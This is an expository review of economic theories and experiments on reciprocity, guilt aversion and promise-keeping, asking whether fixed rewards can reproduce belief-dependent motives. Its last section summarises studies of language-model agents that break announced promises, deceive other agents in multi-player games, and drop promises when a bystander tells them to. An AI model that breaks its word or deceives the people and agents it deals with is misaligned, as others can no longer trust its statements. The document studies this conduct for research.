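Unused options also affect how kind an action is. If player 1 could only reach, his action would be neither kind nor unkind. But some unused options shouldn't count. Suppose a proposer can offer an equal split of 10 or keep 9 and offer 1. If he expects the other player to accept, the kindness of the greedy offer is −2. If he could also set off a bomb that left each of them with −100, the least he could give her would fall to −100, and the kindness of the same greedy offer would rise to 48.5. Rabin's definition and Dufwenberg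 and Kirchsteiger's both avoid this by excluding wasteful strategies that hurt both players from the minimum.

### Judging kindness during play

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, player 2 sees whether player 1 cooperated and then makes her own choice. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Rabin's theory treats the players as if they chose whole strategies at the same time. It therefore allows an equilibrium in which player 2 would cooperate even if player 1 defected, because in that equilibrium he never does.

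Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger instead have her judge his kindness again after each move and treat the move as deliberate. If he defects, she always defects. If he cooperates, she cooperates when Y is above 1 and defects when Y is below 1/2. When Y is between 1/2 and 1, she cooperates with probability 2 − 1/Y in equilibrium, which is 2/3 when Y is 0.75.

She randomises in this middle range because his cooperation is less kind the more he expects her to return it. If he is sure she will cooperate, he believes that cooperating raises her payoff from 0 to 1, compared with 0 to 2 if he is sure she will defect. A reward that depends on his move can reproduce her equilibrium behaviour when Y is above 1 or below 1/2, but no fixed reward can make randomising her only optimal policy.

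She reassesses kindness at every step, so her utility function differs after each history and her ranking of plans can change as play proceeds. The equilibrium that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger define therefore rules out a profitable change at any single point, but not one that combines changes at several points. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists if players may randomise. An agent with a fixed reward on histories has no comparable reason to change its ranking of plans.

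A reciprocal first mover's preferences can also depend on what he thinks the second mover expects, even when her plan stays the same. Suppose the proposer can again offer 5 or 1 out of 10, and the responder plans to reject the offer of 1, which would leave both with nothing. If he thinks she expects an offer of 5, her plan does him no harm, and he offers 5. If he thinks she expects an offer of 1, he takes her plan as an attempt to deny him 9. A sufficiently reciprocal proposer then offers 1, knowing that she will reject it, to deny her 5. As with Rabin's two strict equilibria, no fixed reward can give him both preferences.

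### Reacting to options, character or strategies

Battigalli and Dufwenberg mention three models of reciprocity that do not use psychological games. In one of them, by Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2008), a person cares more about someone who has left her a more generous set of options. Roughly, one set is more generous than another if it raises the most she can get and does not raise the most the other person can get by more than that. When player 1 reaches, the most player 2 can get rises from 5 to 9 whatever he expects her to do, so her response does not depend on p.

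A designer can reproduce this motive exactly by recording the options player 1 had and the options he left open. The resulting reward is the person's own utility, so it meets all five standards. As a substitute for kindness based on expectations, the same reward can match one situation, and also the ranking of policies if the recorded options determine p. But it fails standard 3, because player 2's best reply in the reaching game changes with p while the options remain the same.

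The other two models concern character. In Levine's (1998) model, how much a person cares about someone else's payoff depends partly on how altruistic she thinks he is. Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) also let preferences depend on the other person's type. These types describe what a person is like, whereas the types in games with intentions also specify what a player means to do.

Suppose half of all proposers are generous and offer an equal split whenever they can, while the rest always keep 8 out of 10. A responder who is offered 2 can infer that the proposer is not generous if an equal split was available, but she learns nothing about the proposer if 2 was the only possible offer. If she wants to reject only ungenerous proposers, she may therefore reject the offer in the first case and accept it in the second, even though she does not care what the proposer expected her to do.

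If the state includes the proposer's true type, a fixed reward can reproduce this motive exactly, even though the agent has to estimate the type. If the designer records only an estimate of the type for each history, the reward works as long as each type keeps behaving the same way. If generous proposers also started offering 2, the old estimates would be wrong and the reward would fail standard 5.

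Segal and Sobel's approach makes preferences depend on strategies. In the reaching game, player 2 could add player 1's payoff, weighted by Y(4p − 2), to her own, where p is now the probability that she takes in equilibrium. This gives the same equilibria as the kindness formula. But p is part of her policy, so the weight is not a fixed function of the history. If the designer fixes p in advance, the reward meets standard 1 but fails standard 4, like the recorded policies in the gift example.

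| What the person reacts to | What the state must include | Can a fixed reward reproduce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Options | the other's options and those he left open | yes |
| Character | the other's type | yes, with the type as a hidden part of the state |
| Strategies | the strategies in use | no |
| Kindness based on expectations | the other's expectations | only if something in the state determines them |

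### The same offer with different alternatives

Experiments on reciprocity often use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) studied a mini-ultimatum game, in which the proposer has only a few possible offers. They found that responders reject the same offer at systematically different rates depending on which other offers the proposer could have made. A utility that depends only on the final payoffs cannot explain this, because the other possible offers don't change the payoffs from accepting or from rejecting.

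In 2013 and 2014, students at the University of Hamburg played twelve games of this kind online. In every game, the proposer could keep 8 and offer 2. The table shows how many of the 427 responders rejected this offer in five of the two-option games.

| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The same offer again | 36% |
| An offer that was worse for the responder | 32% |
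| An equal split of 10 | 57% |
| An offer that gave the responder more than the proposer (two games) | 48% and 49% |

Each responder decided about every possible offer in all twelve games, and the researchers paid only 43 of the responders, so these rates may differ from those in a single game played for money. More than a third rejected an offer of 2 even though the proposer had no real choice, so these responders cannot have cared only about intentions. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) include both the outcome and the intention behind it. They multiply the difference between the two players' payoffs by a factor that measures how deliberate the unkindness was. The factor is lower when any higher offer would have left the proposer with less than the responder.

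This helps explain why fewer responders rejected the offer in the last row than when an equal split was available. The midpoint formula makes the wrong prediction for one of the games in the last row. The other offer in that game would have given the responder the most, so keeping 8 should have seemed especially unkind. Falk and Fischbacher's model did worse in the five games with four options, where it predicted equal rejection rates but the actual rates ranged from 48 to 62 per cent.

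These results show that alternatives matter, but a fixed reward can depend on alternatives if the state includes them. Suppose accepting 2 always earns an agent 2, while rejecting it earns 3 if an equal split was available and 0 otherwise. The agent then rejects the offer only when the proposer could have split the money equally, even though the reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The predictions for the Hamburg games also assumed that every proposer expected the responder to accept, so the researchers did not test what happens when that expectation changes.

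The kindness formula itself gives expectations only a limited role in such games. Suppose the proposer offers 2 when he could have offered 5, and let r be the probability he assigns to rejection of the lower offer. If he is sure she would accept 5, the kindness of his offer is −1.5 − r, which is negative for every r. Rejecting costs the responder 2 and costs him 8, so she rejects when

8Y(1.5 + r) > 2

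The responder rejects the low offer if Y is above about 0.17 and accepts it if Y is below 0.1, regardless of what the proposer expected. Her choice depends on r only when Y is between these values, so even a belief-dependent motive could look like a fixed dislike of avoidable low offers.

### Testing whether expectations matter

To test whether reciprocity depends on beliefs, an experimenter has to vary the first mover's expectation while keeping the action and the alternatives the same. The reaching game is well suited to this because a player 2 with Y = 1 should take if she learns that p is 0.6 and give if she learns that p is 0.9. Someone who reacts only to options should make the same choice both times.

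The test could confuse a response to player 1's expectation with a response to his character. When p is 0.9, player 1 expects only 1.8 from reaching, so player 2 may conclude that he is generous and reward him for that, even if his expectation itself does not matter to her. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could also show her how much player 1 gave away in an unrelated task. If p still affects her choice among first movers who gave the same amount, character becomes a less likely explanation. The experimenter also has to keep player 1 from knowing that player 2 will see his stated expectation, or he could claim to expect the worst to seem kind.

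Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, had participants play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a mini-ultimatum game, and asked them what they expected and what they thought others expected. In both games, about 80 per cent of first movers chose what was best for their own payoff, what reciprocity theory predicted, or both. Nearly all of the others were kinder than the theory predicted. The published version reports that second movers behaved in line with the theory.

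This is better evidence about beliefs than changing the alternatives provides, because the predictions use each participant's own expectations. But it does not test the causal effect of those expectations, since the researchers did not assign them at random. Some of the first movers' choices are consistent with both selfishness and reciprocity.

Pelligra (2011) found evidence against the theory in a trust game. He varied the players' payoffs if the first mover did not trust, so that trusting was kind in some versions and unkind in others. Second movers were equally trustworthy in all versions. Other motives seem to have mattered more in that experiment, and guilt is an obvious candidate.

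### Opposite effects in the trust game

Guilt and reciprocity can both lead a trustee to share, but the truster's expectations affect these motives in opposite ways. Staying out gives each player 5, sharing gives each 10, and grabbing gives the trustee 14 and the truster nothing. The truster believes the trustee will share with probability q.

By trusting, she believes she is giving the trustee 10q + 14(1 − q) = 14 − 4q. By staying out, she would give him 5. Her kindness is therefore

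(14 − 4q − 5) / 2 = 4.5 − 2q

Trusting him is always kind, but less so when she is confident that he will share, because she then expects him to end up with less. His own kindness is 5 if he shares and −5 if he grabs. The table compares a trustee who feels guilt (θ = 0.6) with a reciprocal trustee (Y = 0.12).

| q | Guilt: sharing is worth | Guilt: grabbing is worth | Reciprocity: sharing is worth | Reciprocity: grabbing is worth |
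|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.6 | 11.62 | 12.38 |

When q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the guilty trustee switches from grabbing to sharing, while the reciprocal trustee does the opposite. The reciprocal trustee's choice depends on q only if Y is between about 0.09 and 0.16. Above that range he always shares after trust, so a fixed bonus for sharing reproduces his choices.

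A guilt-averse trustee feels no guilt if he shares, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that a reciprocal trustee may feel well disposed towards the truster as he shares. Asking trustees how they feel could therefore help to distinguish the two motives.

A trustee may also have both motives. Raising q by 0.1 makes sharing more attractive by θ through guilt and less attractive by 2Y through reciprocity. If θ is 0.24 and Y is 0.12, these effects cancel, and he prefers sharing by 1.4 at every value of q. An experimenter who changed only q would find no effect on his choice. A fixed bonus of 5.4 for sharing would give him the same preference at every q, although both motives depend on q. But if grabbing paid 16 instead of 14, the same trustee would share only when q was below 0.5, and no fixed bonus could reproduce that.

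## Promises and expectations in human experiments

People who promise to share in a trust game usually share more often than people who make no promise. Economists have two main explanations. People may dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects of them. Or a promise may raise the truster's expectation, and the trustee shares because he would feel guilty about disappointing her. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, called these the commitment-based and expectation-based explanations.

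Let c be a fixed cost of breaking a promise. After a promise, grabbing is worth 14 − c on the first explanation and 14 − 10θq on the second. Only the first is a fixed reward on messages and actions, because the second depends on q. The two are equal when c = 10θq, so an experimenter cannot tell which explanation is right by counting kept promises. The experimenter has to change the promise without changing the expectation, or the other way round.

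### Which comes first, the choice or the belief

The expectation-based explanation comes from *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006). At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 230 pairs of participants played five versions of a trust game for dollars. The basic version had the same payoffs as the trust game used so far, except that a truster whose partner shared received 12 with probability 5/6 and otherwise nothing, an average of 10. A truster who received nothing therefore couldn't be sure that her partner had grabbed.

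In two versions, the trustee could first write the truster a message. Trustees chose whether to share without knowing whether the truster had trusted them. Afterwards, trusters guessed what percentage of trustees had shared, and trustees guessed the average guess of the trusters who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points of the right answer earned $5.

In the basic game, 44 per cent of trustees shared without messages and 67 per cent with them. Across the two versions with trustee messages, 79 per cent of trustees who promised to share did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. In every version, trustees who shared thought that trusters expected more sharing than trustees who did not share thought they did. In the basic game with messages, the average guess of the trusters' expectation was 73 per cent among trustees who shared and 45 per cent among those who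 did not.

That is what simple guilt predicts, but the belief may have followed from the choice. People tend to assume that others think and act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A trustee who shares because he dislikes cheating may assume that most trustees share and that trusters know this, so he guesses a high number. By the same reasoning, a trustee who grabs guesses a low number. Guesses and choices would then be correlated even if nobody felt guilty about disappointing expectations. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. Vanberg points out that the inference may be reasonable, because one's own choice is some evidence about what similar people do.

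Charness and Dufwenberg nevertheless argue against a fixed cost of lying. Such a cost cannot explain generosity when nobody has said anything, and it wrongly implies that poker players suffer when they bluff. A fixed reward could exempt poker if it depended on which game is being played. They also compare trustees who could write messages with trustees who could only receive them, and find no significant difference in sharing between the two groups for a given guess about what the truster expected.

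This comparison is weak evidence against a promise cost. If choices shape guesses, holding the guess constant removes part of any effect the promise had. Only 24 of the 42 trustees who could write made a promise, which dilutes the effect further. Even so, at any guess above about 5 per cent, estimated sharing is higher among those who could write. Promises also went with a much larger difference in behaviour than in beliefs. Trustees who promised had an average guess 8 points higher than the others (63 against 55 per cent), but their rate of sharing was 46 points higher. Some of the difference in sharing may exist because people who already meant to share were more willing to promise.

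The guesses also cast doubt on the assumption that trusters are sensible and self-interested. In one version without messages, each player got 7 dollars if the truster stayed out. Eleven of 48 trusters still trusted, though on average they thought only 36 per cent of trustees would share, which makes trusting worth about 3.60 dollars. These trusters were generous, careless or fond of risk, so a trustee cannot safely infer from trust alone that q is high.

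### Showing the trustee what the truster expects

An experimenter can remove the false consensus problem by telling the trustee, before he chooses, what his partner expects. The partner has already written that number down, so the trustee's choice can't influence it. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments that did this with 455 students in Sweden and Norway.

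None of the three experiments involved promises. In the first, one person divided 120 Swedish kronor with a stranger after reading the stranger's guess of the average gift. In the second, a truster could send 50 Norwegian kroner, which became 250, and the trustee read the truster's guess of the most common repayment before deciding how much to return. The third used the basic game of Charness and Dufwenberg with the payoffs converted to kroner.

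| What the second person decided | Pairs analysed | Correlation between guess shown and generosity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of 120 kronor to give | 84 | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| How much of 250 kroner to return | 88 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Whether to share or grab | 44 | −0.07 | 0.65 |

None of the correlations differs significantly from zero. In the third experiment, trustees who shared had seen an average guess of 42 per cent, and trustees who grabbed had seen 46 per cent. In the matching version of the Santa Barbara experiment, trustees stated their own beliefs, which averaged 54 per cent among those who shared and 40 per cent among those who grabbed. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that false consensus probably produced the earlier pattern.

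The samples are too small to exclude a modest effect. With 44 pairs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the last correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.23. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) also lists nine studies that support guilt aversion without promises, and mentions one of them, by Khalmetski and co-authors, as a possible way to reconcile the conflicting results. For instance, opposite responses could cancel out and produce a zero correlation, because people who feel guilt give more when the recipient expects more, while people who enjoy surprising others may give more when the recipient expects little.

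The method also depends on withholding information. The experimenters did not tell trusters that their partners would see their guesses, because trusters who knew this could have gained by exaggerating. They did tell the people dividing the 120 kronor that the recipient had guessed without knowing the guess would be shared. Nobody lied to the participants, but the procedure has two possible drawbacks. A person who reads a guess that wasn't meant for him may feel less obliged to meet it than an expectation his partner had openly expressed. And if students learn that experimenters pass guesses on, later participants may start to exaggerate, so their guesses will no longer show what they expect.

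### When the truster expects too much

Under simple guilt, people feel guilty about disappointing even greedy expectations, such as those of a taxi driver who expects the whole wallet. If people resent such expectations, their guilt should grow with expectations only up to a point.

Suppose someone dividing 120 kronor has θ = 2 but ignores any part of an expectation above an equal split. He gives 30 to a recipient who expects 30, and 60 to one who expects 60. He also gives 60 to one who expects 100, or less if such a high expectation annoys him. If gifts first rise and then fall as expectations increase, the correlation between gifts and expectations can be near zero even though expectations affect giving.

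In the Swedish data, six of the 84 recipients expected more than half of the money. When Ellingsen and colleagues left these six out, the correlation moved from −0.08 to −0.01. When they also left out the four people who had given everything away, it rose to 0.10 (p = 0.40). Both changes are in the direction a limit on guilt predicts, but they are small, so greedy expectations were probably not hiding a strong effect of guilt in the rest of the sample.

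A limit of this kind would make a fixed reward slightly more useful. Above the limit, guilt no longer changes with the expectation, so a constant penalty could reproduce it. Below the limit, the designer would still need to know the expectation. If guilt fell at very high expectations, the designer would need to know them there too.

### Promises made by somebody else

The disclosure experiments test guilt without promises. Vanberg instead separated the promise from the expectation it creates. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, with a different partner each time. Two participants first exchanged up to two short messages each, and 79 per cent of participants' messages contained a promise to share. The computer then chose one of the two to be the dictator, who made the only decision, and the other to be the recipient. The dictator had the same choice as the trustee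 in the Santa Barbara game, with payoffs in euros.

Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a different recipient. These dictators knew about the switch and could read their new recipient's earlier conversation. Recipients knew that there was a 50% chance of a switch, but never learned whether one had happened. A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations whether the dictator was the person who had made it or a stranger, and the dictators knew this. Simple guilt predicts the same amount of sharing in both cases.

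The table shows the results for all 768 decisions. The belief column gives the dictators' average estimate of how strongly the recipient expected sharing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Recipient | Dictator's own promise in the chat | Second-order belief | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | yes | 0.80 | 73% |
| Same person | no | 0.60 | 52% |
| New person, who had received a promise | yes, to someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
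| New person, who had received a promise | no | 0.70 | 54% |
| New person, who had received no promise | yes, to someone else | 0.62 | 52% |
| New person, who had received no promise | no | 0.58 | 56% |

Sharing was between 52 and 56 per cent in every row except the one where dictators had made a promise to the person they now faced. A penalty for breaking one's own promise to that person fits this pattern well. The reward only needs a record of who heard the promise, as in the earlier example with one bit of memory for each partner.

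The difference between 73 and 54 per cent is also fairly consistent across sessions. Participants within a session met many of the same people, so Vanberg treated each of the six sessions as one observation. The comparison has a p-value of 0.03, which is possible with six observations only if the difference goes in the same direction in every session. Beliefs in these two rows were close, at 0.80 and 0.76, so it's hard to attribute the whole difference to expectations.

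Dictators who had chatted with their recipient without promising anything shared only 52 per cent of the time. This suggests that the sharing was not simply kindness towards someone they had chatted with, although people who make no promises may be less generous to begin with. Another possibility is that the dictators were honouring an agreement, since both participants could make promises and an exchange of promises resembles an informal deal. A fixed reward could cover this motive too, if the designer recorded both players' messages.

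The experiment gives much less information about whether expectations matter at all. Within each condition, dictators who thought the recipient expected more shared more often, which could reflect guilt or false consensus. Comparing the switched dictators is a better test, because a stranger's promise had changed what their new recipients expected. Among dictators who had promised someone else, the belief about what the new recipient expected was 0.76 when she had received a promise and 0.62 when she had not, yet sharing differed by only two percentage points.

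Under simple guilt, a trustee shares when their sensitivity θ is above 0.4/q, which is 0.53 at a q of 0.76 and 0.65 at a q of 0.62. If these average beliefs are taken at face value, the difference between them would change the choices only of dictators with a θ between 0.53 and 0.65. If few people are in that range, simple guilt also predicts almost no change.

Vanberg adds that the commitment-based explanation is compatible with feelings of guilt. People may feel guilty about breaking a promise because they have violated an obligation, whether or not they have disappointed anyone. On this view, asking trustees whether they would feel guilty cannot settle the dispute, because a yes is consistent with both explanations.

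### Different expectations after the same promise

The switched dictators had made no promise to the people whose expectations varied. *Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) was therefore designed to vary the expectation while leaving the promise in place. In the experiment, a dictator could write to a recipient, who then either left with 2 dollars or stayed in the game. If the recipient stayed, a random draw gave the dictator either a reliable device, with a 5/6 chance that she would be able to keep her promise, or an unreliable one, with a 1/6 chance.

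Both players knew which device they had, but only the dictator learned whether she could keep her promise. If she could, she chose to perform none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Full performance paid her 10 dollars and the recipient 12, while no performance paid her 14 and the recipient nothing.

Suppose the recipient expects the dictator to perform in full whenever she can. He then expects 12 × 5/6 = 10 dollars with the reliable device and 12 × 1/6 = 2 dollars with the unreliable one. The table shows the value of each choice to a dictator who can perform and has a guilt sensitivity of 2.

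| Share of the promise she keeps | Recipient gets | Worth to her, reliable device | Worth to her, unreliable device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | 10 |
| A quarter | 3 | −1 | 13 |
| Half | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 12 | 10 | 10 |

A dictator who cares about the recipient's expectations performs in full with the reliable device but only a quarter as much with the unreliable one. A dictator who cares only about her own promise behaves the same with both, because she made the promise before knowing which device she would have and can keep it equally well with either.

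Ederer and Stremitzer found that the reliable device raised performance, mainly among dictators who had made a promise. This is good evidence that expectations affect promise-keeping. The draw takes place after the recipient decides to stay, so the two devices do not attract different kinds of recipients. The recipient also learns at the end whether the dictator could have performed, so the dictator cannot use an unreliable device as an excuse. The experimenters also did not have to conceal the purpose of any guess.

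One possible weakness of the design is that each dictator stated what she would do with each device before learning which one she had. Seeing the two cases side by side may have encouraged some dictators to treat them differently, even if they would have made the same choice in both cases considered separately.

Ederer and Stremitzer estimated each participant's sensitivity to guilt. Slightly fewer than half showed none, and the rest varied widely. A single value of θ therefore describes the group poorly, and so would a single penalty meant to replace guilt.

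They propose conditional guilt aversion, in which a person cares about another's expectation only if her own promise supports it. The promise may make her feel responsible for an expectation she helped create, or it may draw her attention to that expectation. This would explain why promises from strangers had no visible effect in Jena, and why Ellingsen and colleagues found no effect when nobody had made a promise.

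### Varying the promise and the expectation together

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues combined the two kinds of variation in one experiment. They followed Vanberg's procedure with 192 students in Rome, but set the chance that the computer would switch a recipient at either 25 or 75 per cent. They announced this chance after the chat. As before, only the dictators learned whether a switch had happened.

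A recipient who has received a promise should expect more when a switch is unlikely, because she will probably face the person who made the promise. Her expectation cannot depend on whether a switch actually occurs. The experimenters can therefore compare dictators who face the same expectation but differ in whether they made the promise themselves. They can also compare dictators who made the same promise but face different expectations.

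The table gives the predictions of four theories. The mixed theory adds simple guilt to a fixed promise cost.

| Comparison | Promise cost | Simple guilt | Both, added | Guilt only after one's own promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator promised this recipient: 25% or 75% chance of a switch | same | more sharing at 25% | more sharing at 25% | more sharing at 25% |
| Same chance of a switch: own promise or a stranger's | more with own | same | more with own | more with own |
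| A stranger promised this recipient: 25% or 75% chance of a switch | same | more sharing at 25% | more sharing at 25% | same |

Only the last row separates the added effects from conditional guilt. That comparison requires expectations to vary among dictators who have not promised the recipient anything, which the two chances of a switch make possible.

The procedure changed beliefs as intended. Among recipients who had received a promise, the average expectation of sharing was 0.74 when a switch was unlikely and 0.55 when it was likely. The corresponding estimates from dictators who had made a promise were 0.80 and 0.66. Without a promise, the chance of a switch made almost no difference, and all the averages were close to 0.4.

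The dictators' beliefs changed less than the recipients' did, which limits the test of guilt. By the same calculation as for the Jena experiment, only dictators with a θ between 0.50 and 0.61 would share at 0.80 and grab at 0.66, so even widespread guilt could produce only a small difference in sharing. Ederer and Stremitzer's device provides a more powerful test. If the recipient expects full performance whenever it is possible, his expected payoff changes from 2 to 10 dollars, and every dictator with a θ above 1/3 should respond.

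### Adding a promise cost to guilt

The evidence is strongest that people dislike breaking their own promise to the person who heard it. Expectations alone do not easily explain the Jena results, but a fixed aversion to breaking promises cannot alone explain why dictators who had made the same promise kept it more often when the device was reliable. Together, the experiments support the view that people dislike breaking a promise in itself, and dislike it more when the other person expects them to keep it. The evidence that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations when they have made no promise is weaker and more mixed.

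The two effects seem likely to interact rather than simply add up, but these experiments do not establish this. Dictators who had promised responded more strongly to the device, which suggests an interaction. However, people chose whether to promise, and those who care most about disappointing others may also be more willing to do so. The weak results for strangers' promises do not settle the question either, because those promises changed beliefs only slightly.

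The distinction matters for anyone who writes a reward. Let m be 1 if the trustee has promised this truster to share and 0 if he hasn't. If the effects add up, grabbing is worth

14 − cm − 10θq

If expectations count only after a promise, it is worth

14 − m(c + 10θq)

Suppose c is 2 and θ is 0.6. Sharing is worth 10 in every case.

| Promise to this truster | q | Grabbing is worth, effects added | Grabbing is worth, guilt only after a promise |
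|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| yes | 0.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| no | 0.8 | 9.2 | 14 |
| no | 0.2 | 12.8 | 14 |

The two formulas make the same predictions for trustees who have promised, so an experiment with only those trustees could not distinguish them. At q = 0.8, the additive formula predicts that a trustee who made no promise will share, while the interaction formula predicts that he will grab.

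Under both formulas, a trustee who has made a promise shares when q = 0.8 and grabs when q = 0.2. A fixed reward therefore also has to depend on a recorded event that determines q, such as the type of device or the announced chance of a switch. If the promise and the event interact, the designer has to set a penalty for each combination of the two, because adding separate penalties for the broken promise and the event would penalize a trustee who had promised nothing for guilt he does not feel.

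## Language-model agents in trust and promise games

A language model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) computes a probability for each possible continuation of the text it receives. If that text contains the rules of a trust game and the messages so far, the transcript determines the model's probability of sharing, so its policy is a function of history.

A language model's policy is a function of its history, but the model could still have a belief-dependent objective. A guilt-averse human trustee can't observe q either. He estimates it from what he has seen and heard, so his policy is also a function of his history, even though his utility depends on q.

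Calling a language model's choice belief-dependent is a claim about how the model gets from the transcript to the choice. Suppose two models both share after promising to. The first has learned from its training text that people who write "I promise" usually keep their word. The second estimates how strongly the truster expects it to share, and shares if the estimate is high enough. If the truster replies that she never counts on such messages, the first model still shares but the second grabs. The choices are reversed when nobody has promised anything but the truster is sure that the trustee will share.

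Experiments of this kind can rule out a particular fixed reward, such as a constant penalty for breaking a promise, but not every fixed reward. Once an experimenter writes q into the transcript, q is part of the history, and a fixed reward can depend on it.

### How often models break promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games with three to five players. Each prompt stated what the model and the other players had "publicly announced", then asked for the model's actual choice. The most common of five answers counted as the model's decision. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

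In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 in enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each ends up with 3. A diner who announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one gets 6.8 and leaves the other four with 1.8 each. A fixed penalty above 3.8 for breaking the announcement would prevent this. Guilt could also prevent it. If the other four believed the announcements, each gets 1.2 less than they expected, and if guilt adds up across the four, a θ above 0.79 is enough. A broken promise therefore puts upper limits on the penalty and θ, but doesn't show whether either is above zero.

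Even these limits mean little here, because the prompts included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." A model that follows this instruction should ignore both promises and expectations. The models were also assigned their promises instead of choosing to make them. Assigning promises gives every model the same decisions, but a model may treat a statement that it made a promise differently from a promise it wrote itself.

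Models broke their promises in 72.9 per cent of cases where they could gain by doing so without harming the group, but in only 38.4 per cent of cases where their gain would come at the group's expense. An example of the first kind is an agent that has announced it will stay at home but goes to a half-empty bar, which gains it 10 and leaves nobody worse off. Simple guilt imposes no penalty here, since nobody gets less than they expected, while a fixed promise cost still applies. Guilt therefore predicts the direction of the gap, but so does an ordinary concern for other people's payoffs. The two kinds of opportunity also mostly came from different games with different stakes.

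GPT-5.1 also rated the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of cases showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking a promise. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it.

### Promises the models make themselves

In a second experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) had the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and each condition had 20 runs.

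How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but broke it 61.9 per cent of the time in another, and Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. In the dinner game, GPT-5.2 and Llama had almost the same rate (96.7 and 98.4 per cent) but ordered different dishes. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish whatever they had announced and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. Anyone who believed Llama's announcements got more than they expected, so simple guilt would be zero, although almost every announcement was false.

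A falling rate can also be misleading. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds they announced the expensive dish instead. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, yet they ordered the same dish and earned the same 2.00 throughout.

These ratings are first-order beliefs about whether others will keep their word. The experiment did not measure what an agent thought the others expected of it. It did vary the mix of models in a group, which affected earnings a good deal. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37. But the groups stayed the same after the announcements, so the experiment did not include the partner switch that Vanberg used. The prompts again included an instruction to maximise.

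*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) comes closer to changing an expectation after a promise. Agents make promises in a scripted workplace chat, and either the recipient or a bystander then cancels them. If the recipient cancels a promise, she no longer expects the agent to act and the agent is no longer obligated, so neither guilt nor respect for promises requires it to act. Smaller models kept the promise anyway, which looks like a response to the recorded words.

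Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped the promise when anyone directly told them to, even a bystander. A bystander's remark gives little reason to think that the recipient's expectation has changed, so neither simple guilt nor a promise cost explains this well. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. The simplest explanation seems to be that the models generally follow the latest instruction, though most runs used only one sample.

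### Information about the partner

Other experiments involve no promise and instead change what a model is told about its partner. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) has nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and tells each how similar its partner is to it, as a score from 0 to 100 per cent. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly to full cooperation as the score rose, while Gemini and Grok changed over several levels. A number in the prompt can therefore change a model's choice, but this number is mainly evidence of what the partner will do, whereas guilt depends on what the partner expects.

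Each point in that experiment uses ten samples, so the standard error is 16 percentage points if a model cooperates about half the time. That is small enough to detect an abrupt switch but too large to measure a modest effect of guilt.

*TriEx* (2026) suggests a useful control. It changes only the numbers in a prompt that describe beliefs about other players, and compares the effect with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. An experiment that adds a whole sentence also needs a comparison with a neutral sentence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted models while they reasoned about a move on a grid, and even a neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred action in 9.6 per cent of cases.

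Several papers report a "guilt parameter" for language models, meaning a dislike of being ahead, which depends only on payoffs. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found higher values in models than in humans. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the parameter at about 0.542 for Google's Gemma. With that value, grabbing in the trust game used so far would be worth 14 − 0.542 × 14 = 6.4 to Gemma, so it would share regardless of what the truster expected. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* uses the term in the same sense for GPT-4o, after fifty sessions of prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games.

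None of these experiments varies the expectation and the promise independently and also switches the partner after a promise. Cancelling a promise changes both the expectation and the obligation. No published experiment seems to have tested a language model directly for simple guilt yet.

### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for an estimate of q inside the model with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict a quantity from the numbers the model computes internally. They can then test whether the estimate influences the model's choice by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to those numbers while the model runs. If it does, raising the estimate should make sharing more likely even though the transcript stays the same.

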